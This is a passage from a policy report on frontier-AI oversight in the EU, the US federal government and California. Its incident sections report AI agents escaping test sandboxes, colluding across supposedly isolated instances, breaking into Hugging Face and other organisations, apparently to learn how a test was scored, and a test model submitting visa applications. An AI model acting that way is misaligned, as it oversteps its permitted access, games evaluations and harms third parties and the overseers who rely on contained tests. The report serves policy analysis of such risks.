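The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office to handle its new enforcement tasks. AP reported on 31 July that the office was already adding 38 people, but Soares explains that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

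Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for stronger enforcement, estimates that about 35 people work on enforcement. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which also cites Touzet, reports that overseeing the most powerful models would probably take more than 150 people. If both figures are right, the office has about 23% of the staff it needs, and adding all 38 proposed posts would raise that to about 49%.

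These percentages depend on the estimate that 150 staff are needed, and neither article explains how that estimate was made. The figure for current staff is also debatable. If the compliance team's 34 people spent all their time on frontier models, the share would be about 48%. They probably don't, since the office also has to enforce copyright and transparency rules. Still, the gap between 35 and 150 is large enough that the office could be seriously short of staff even if the estimate of need is much too high.

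Hiring is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales can't compete with salaries at AI companies, according to Dagens PS. The office has tried to compensate by appointing an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser and inviting bids for technical assistance that includes evaluating the safety of AI agents. The scientific panel has 60 experts, but the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* notes that most of them work in academia. They can advise on a difficult test, but they can't replace full-time staff who follow a developer from one release to the next.

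### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office's new powers took effect, OpenAI lost control of two models during a cybersecurity test. According to Stan, the models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

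METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Stan describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR's slightly different explanation is that the agents' main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

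The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A duty to report incidents is of limited use in such a case, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave the models real internet access when they should have been in a simulation. The models used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

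### Does the Act reach testing before release?

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, which may put them outside the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

The best argument for the Commission is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans similarly suggested in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48.

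A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and that "development" then means later work on the same model. This reading is possible, but the Act would then not apply when an escape could do the most harm, because developers usually test a model's most dangerous abilities before release, sometimes with its safeguards switched off.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in "real-world conditions", but this probably won't help the Commission, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. These tests were supposed to stay in the laboratory.

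The Commission would have an easier case if some of the models were already on sale in the EU, since the exemption covers only work before release. Stan describes Sol as OpenAI's flagship, which suggests that at least one of them may have been on sale. Where the damage occurred could also matter, because Article 55 concerns risks to the EU. This may be why the Commission asked both companies whether the incidents had affected European organisations.

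### From the first requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. More than 30 companies had received requests for information by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier.

Accounts also differ on how many companies received questions about each topic. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 companies received questions about copyright. Her figures fit better with the Commission's total of just over 30, reported in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies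 using new AI powers* (2026).

The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, whether they follow the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some developers received no request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. Virkkunen said the office also sent guidance on carrying out an external evaluation.

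| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect |
| By 26 August | The office sends its first information requests |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor advanced models |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the Commission is investigating the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents |
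| 6 November | The office sends both companies further questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or January |

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the October inquiry an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Constantin, summarising the report, writes that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

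In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

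Bloomberg's report of a coming investigation relies on unnamed sources. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

### Slow enforcement or gradual escalation?

The Commission says it prefers dialogue and uses formal powers when dialogue isn't enough. Its record so far fits that. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. In the incident cases, officials started with documents provided voluntarily, then sent binding questions, and then more specific ones. Persuading a developer to fix a problem can also be quicker than going to court.

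Critics say the AI Office is too small and too cautious. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained in July that "Europe’s response to it has been silence". The office could not compel answers then. It gained that power on 2 August but took roughly ten to fourteen weeks to send binding questions about the incidents, depending on whether one counts to the October reports or the November questions. Touzet told Soares that how the office acts in its first few months will probably shape enforcement for years.

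In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, several civil-society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others ask the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. This second request seems more important, because information requests mostly produce the developer's own account. The FAA's experience with MCAS showed how badly a regulator can go wrong when that account is out of date. The AI Office will struggle to detect an outdated account if it never evaluates a model itself.

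Dialogue also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the regulator, because they cannot tell whether officials in private meetings are securing improvements quickly or accepting weak explanations. The Commission could help, without revealing security details, by publishing how many problems it raised, how many of them developers fixed, and how long the fixes took.

Critics disagree about where a small staff should concentrate. Touzet wants the office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. There are about 10 such developers and 38 people in the safety team, so nearly four people could work on each company. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Dagens PS against devoting all the enforcement staff to the risks in the headlines, such as hacking and loss of control. The two positions are partly compatible, since Touzet also wants the office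 to pay attention to biological risks before an accident puts them in the news.

The AI Office is less independent than its powers suggest. It is part of the Commission, which also handles trade with the United States. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price", according to Soares. The office also helps European companies to develop and spread AI. NISA was in a similar position, inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power. But the companies the AI Office scrutinizes most closely are mostly American, so wanting to promote European industry might make it stricter with them.

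### The precedent of data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows how enforcement of a European technology law can change over a longer period. It took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. After four months, no authority had imposed a large fine. France fined Google €50 million in January 2019, and no authority imposed a larger fine for the next two and a half years.

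Much of the delay came from the law's structure. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads most cross-border cases, so Ireland became responsible for many of the largest American technology firms. Ireland did not finish its first such case against a big technology company until December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000.

Later fines were far larger. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Companies have challenged many of the biggest fines in court, so the amounts are a better measure of how firmly regulators acted than of how much money they collected. Anyone who judged the GDPR by its first year would have badly underestimated how strictly it would later be enforced.

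In November 2025 the Commission proposed softening the law itself by narrowing the definition of personal data, making it easier to train AI on such data, and requiring companies to report fewer data breaches to regulators. The Commission called this simplification, but privacy groups considered it a serious weakening of people's rights. At about the same time, the EU tightened enforcement procedures by adopting deadlines to speed up cross-border cases.

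Coffee's theory predicts that enforcement weakens before the law does, but enforcement of the GDPR grew stronger for years before the Commission proposed substantial changes to the text. Companies may have had less reason to seek a weaker law while regulators rarely enforced it. Alternatively, the EU may have become more worried about its competitiveness, which would have increased the pressure for simpler rules whatever regulators did.

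Pressure to relax the AI Act came sooner than it did for the GDPR. The Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules less than 16 months after it entered into force, before those rules had applied to anyone. That round of amendments did not relax the frontier rules, but the GDPR's history suggests that pressure to soften them could increase after the first large fine.

The AI Office should be able to act faster than the data protection authorities did, because one body oversees all frontier developers and no national authority can hold up its cases. It also needs to act faster, because AI developers replace their leading models within months. Ireland's 2023 decision against Meta came after years of proceedings, but the order to stop the company's data transfers still had a practical effect because the transfers were continuing. If a case against an AI developer took as long, a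 fine might still deter the next violation, but an order to fix or withdraw the model would probably come too late.

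## Federal testing of frontier models in the United States

Federal oversight of frontier models in the United States has rested mainly on presidential orders, which a president can revoke in a day, whereas the EU's AI Office gets its powers from a statute that legislators can change only by passing another. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's reporting rules on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In 2026 his administration began to vet new models itself, and in June it effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, which nobody had done under the old rules. But the government's testing unit has a small budget and no permanent director, and it has stopped publishing its results.

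### The 2023 order and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, mostly gave tasks to federal agencies, but one part applied to developers. A company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, had to tell the government about the training, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the results included whether people could trick the model into bypassing its safeguards.

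Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Republicans and the industry saw this as an overreach. The objection had some force, because Congress had never voted on reporting rules for AI. That also meant a new president could end the duty without asking Congress.

The order gave no official the power to stop a release. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced a few days later and placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was responsible for testing. It relied on voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing test results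 or include every frontier developer.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. The institute survived, but its future looked doubtful. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". A week later, Axios reported that the administration planned deep cuts at the institute, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. The institute has lost staff since then, but AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, does not give a number.

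In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact with the government. Robertson reports in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that part of its purpose was to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. CAISI concentrated on national security risks and compared Chinese models with American ones. For example, it published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The narrower mission did not necessarily weaken its tests, because a small team may test better if it concentrates on a few dangers.

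### Executive Order 14409

The administration's approach changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how capable models had become at hacking. By early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans to review new models. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not block its release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

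A draft executive order asked developers for 90 days of early access. PPC Land reports that the industry objected, as did David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until March. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May. He said the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed on 2 June reduced the period to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

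The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Section 3, on frontier models, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

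The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, to help organisations such as power companies fix weaknesses before attackers find them. This period ends when the first partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does.

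Participation is voluntary, and Section 3 states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. The section also covers fewer dangers than the 2023 order, which applied to models that could evade human control or help people make biological weapons, as well as to cyberattacks.

Trump's order does not mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. On the day he signed it, OpenAI published a paper arguing that civilian scientists at CAISI should oversee frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

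### A ban and a delayed release

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement anyway, using a different law. On 12 June Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

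Another American company, which Axios identifies as Amazon, had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The letter's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.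 Digital Policy Alert records that Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June, and that the department withdrew the directive on 30 June. Because of the withdrawal, the courts may never rule on whether the department had the authority to issue it.

Executive Order 14409 did not prevent any of this. Its ban on compulsory licensing limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers.

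That same month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, although it said this was not how it preferred to release models. Its executives could not explain how the White House was approving customers, according to a report reposted by the University of Georgia as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

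OpenAI announced on 7 July that the general release of GPT 5.6 would begin two days later. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cites a report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied giving approval, saying OpenAI did not need any.

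The official was right about the law, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said it was causing too much confusion for the country and for developers.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Binding on developers? |
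|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 | No, only on federal agencies |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Yes, until 30 June |
| Late June | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | No, but OpenAI complied |
| Early August | Framework for early government access | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | No |
| 3 December | Dates for carrying out the accord | No |

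The only binding step in this list lasted 18 days. It was stricter than anything the government did to a developer under the 2023 order, even though the written rules had become weaker. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Outsiders could not judge the facts in this case because the government did not publish its directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time.

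### The accord and the task force

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the voluntary framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. The Hugging Face intrusion had already shown that models could escape during a developer's own tests, before any government review of a finished model would begin.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, covers this earlier stage. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Developers monitor their models during training and use for dangers including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls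 work, and an outside auditor checks them again. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord therefore covers more dangers and more of a model's life cycle than Executive Order 14409, but it creates no legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no common testing method, and the government does not appoint the auditors. AP notes that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them altogether. Boeing's delegated staff, by contrast, legally represented the regulator.

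Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

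The force also plans a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and bypassed safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident. Trump is restoring part of the reporting that he abolished in 2025, but so far without the legal duty that came with it.

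Since the November elections, the administration has added deadlines to the accord. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the six companies had agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of their board committees by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept a promise such as hiring an auditor, but learning whether the auditor found anything will depend on what the companies or the government choose to publish.

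### A testing unit with $10 million

The testing unit has weakened while the White House has become more active. The unit is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. It was renamed after an order, signed the same day as the accord, told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows.

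CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to AP, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. In July, Axios put the figure at $15 million and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the unit needs $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's AI action plan. The two budget figures are 12% and 18% of that amount. The institute favours a larger unit, but even if the true need were half its estimate, the budget would cover at most about 36% of it.

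The unit has also had three heads since April 2026. Collin Burns lost the job after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. His removal might have protected the unit's neutrality or reflected the administration's hostility to one company. If ties to a developer disqualify candidates, few people with experience of frontier models will remain. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but almost sixteen weeks later it had not, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running both NIST and the unit.

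Meanwhile, in early June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had ordered the unit to stop publishing its evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an entry in a news tracker. They intended the order to last until agencies had put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The framework was ready by early August, but in November AP reported that the unit was still not publishing.

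AP dates the questions from Congress to August, but at least one senator, the Republican Ted Budd, asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research where possible. In his letter, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd accepts that the NSA has the best expertise on cybersecurity. He argues that published findings help other researchers and developers, and that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

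CAISSI's work has not stopped completely. In October the company Scale AI published a chemistry test developed with the unit, on a subject the government chose, along with the results. Its 600 questions cover knowledge that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

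### Closer to the White House

In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the unit, according to CNA. By November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told AP.

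A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The events of June support this, as Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagreed. Officials and the industry had also not agreed on how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards had to be before the government should act. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common severity scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. Supporters also think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and perhaps more money.

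Critics told AP they worried the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. The White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has just negotiated an accord with six of them, so it might not welcome a damaging test result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is losing independence in a similar way, but it keeps its own legal powers. CAISSI has none, and its influence depends on whether people trust its results.

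Coordination and independence do not have to conflict. The White House could decide how to respond to a dangerous model while CAISSI tested it and published a summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report on how a model finds software flaws could help attackers before anyone has fixed them, but CAISSI could publish its conclusions without the methods. Secrecy may also hurt its budget, since it is hard to persuade Congress to pay for tests when most members cannot see the results.

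The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides whether a model crosses it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the tests. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The paper also asks NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The checks would take time and money, but they would not require the government to reveal the classified tests.

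### What drove the changes

A change of government best explains the repeal of the 2023 rules. Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal them and did so on his first day in office, before his officials could study what the reports had contributed. Regulatory complacency is not a likely cause of the repeal, because the order had not been in force long enough. Complacency may help explain why the administration did not replace the order for more than a year.

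The timing suggests that Mythos and the reported bypass of Anthropic's safeguards brought oversight back, and that the summer's intrusions then contributed to the accord. A change of government cannot explain the return, because the same president was in office. Mythos was a warning about what models could do, so the administration began to act before a disaster, unlike most of the governments in Dagher's study. Politics probably contributed too. Sacks had left his White House post in March, and the accord came five weeks before an election, when public anxiety about AI was growing.

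Industry pressure explains some of the limits of this return, such as the cut from 90 days to 30. But regulatory capture does not explain the whole period well, because a captured government would have been unlikely to force Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

Coffee's theory also fits badly, because the strictest enforcement came after the written rule had disappeared. Weingast's theory of political cycles fits better, although CAISI's funding, the measure Weingast uses, had not recovered by November 2026.

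## State laws and the safety frameworks that companies write themselves

Unlike the federal government, California has made developers' safety promises legally binding. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it without the state's permission, so the rules can become less strict even if the law stays the same. Even when the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing employees, they had to apply standards that the FAA had written.

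### What SB 53 requires

The duties in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) depend on a developer's size. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Duty | Who | When |
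|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a changed framework and a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days of a material change |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add risk assessments | By the model's release |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
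| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

A framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could be dangerous, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers simply have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. For example, a developer could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it seldom uses them.

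A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is far higher, at 3% of annual turnover. Repeated violations could cost more, but the law does not specify whether a breach that lasts for weeks counts once or many times. With penalties this low, the law probably depends more on publicity and employees than on fines. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger to the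 attorney general. They also may not mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risks, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 follows part of the advice that Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose more about their models and outsiders check their claims. SB 53 requires the disclosure but not the outside checks. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that the law's lack of detailed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define good ones. But Schuett and colleagues' case for starting with general principles depends on building up regulators' capacity, and the bill itself appropriated no money.

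Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how well the reporting system works. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must produce annual summaries from January 2027, but these will contain only anonymous, combined figures.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can sue if it fails to do so, but the law sets no test for whether the justification is a good one. A developer could also weaken a safeguard, release a model and explain the change four weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the previously published version still applied in the meantime, but the statute does not settle this.

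The best-known change so far is to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023. The company had committed to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. But the company turned some stricter planned ones, such as a demanding level of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry.

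Anthropic's main reason is that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

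The other reason concerns the tests. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the prospect of a costly pause created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities. Karnofsky does not think the company gave in to that pressure. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that crossing the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

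Karnofsky's argument is the stronger of the two, because a rule that punishes a company for finding a danger can make its tests less trustworthy. But letting outside evaluators decide whether a model had crossed the threshold would have reduced the conflict of interest without dropping the pause.

Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. It still promises to delay a model that could dramatically speed up AI research if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it applies mainly when a delay would harm the company least. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances. A later version of its framework strengthened outside review by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust,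 which helps govern the company, request external reviews and approve the reviewers.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. Gallagher believes the old policy failed because it bound only one company, which is close to Anthropic's explanation. She wants minimum standards that bind everyone, and Anthropic also says that third parties should ideally judge the safety of all frontier developers. The two sides therefore disagree less about the remedy than about what a company should do until governments adopt it.

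The revision may not have counted as a change under SB 53. Anthropic says it addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, partly because its policy defines "catastrophic risk" differently. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework that is much thinner than its main policy and has no binding safeguards. She was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues. If her description is fair, making frameworks enforceable encouraged Anthropic to leave its detailed promises in a document that the state does not enforce. Turning voluntary promises into law generally creates this problem, because companies have a reason to promise less when they can be sued over their promises.

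### When a rival lowers its standards

OpenAI has gone further by writing the conditions for weaker safeguards into its framework. Before April 2025, it said it would not release any model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reports that the revised version allows high-risk models with appropriate safeguards. OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder adds that any adjustment in response to a rival must not increase the overall level of risk.

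The reasoning is sound for a single decision, but the risk grows when several developers follow it. Suppose five developers each block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a sixth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 90%. Attackers can use the sixth model, so each of the other developers could argue that relaxing its own safeguards to match would add little risk. If all five did, ten times as many dangerous requests would get through at each of them, and attackers would still have five weaker models to use after the sixth developer fixed its own. A clause like this is much safer if it requires the developer to restore its safeguards once the rival does.

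If OpenAI used the clause, it might not have to publish a justification under SB 53, because it would be following its framework rather than changing it. The state would then have no modified framework to examine, although OpenAI would still have to summarise its risk assessments when it released the model.

Companies can also make their frameworks stricter without a new law. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also announced a rewrite of its framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that close monitoring became mandatory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI imposed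 this requirement within five weeks of the incident, faster than most legislatures could have, but it can also remove the requirement without a legislature's approval.

### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

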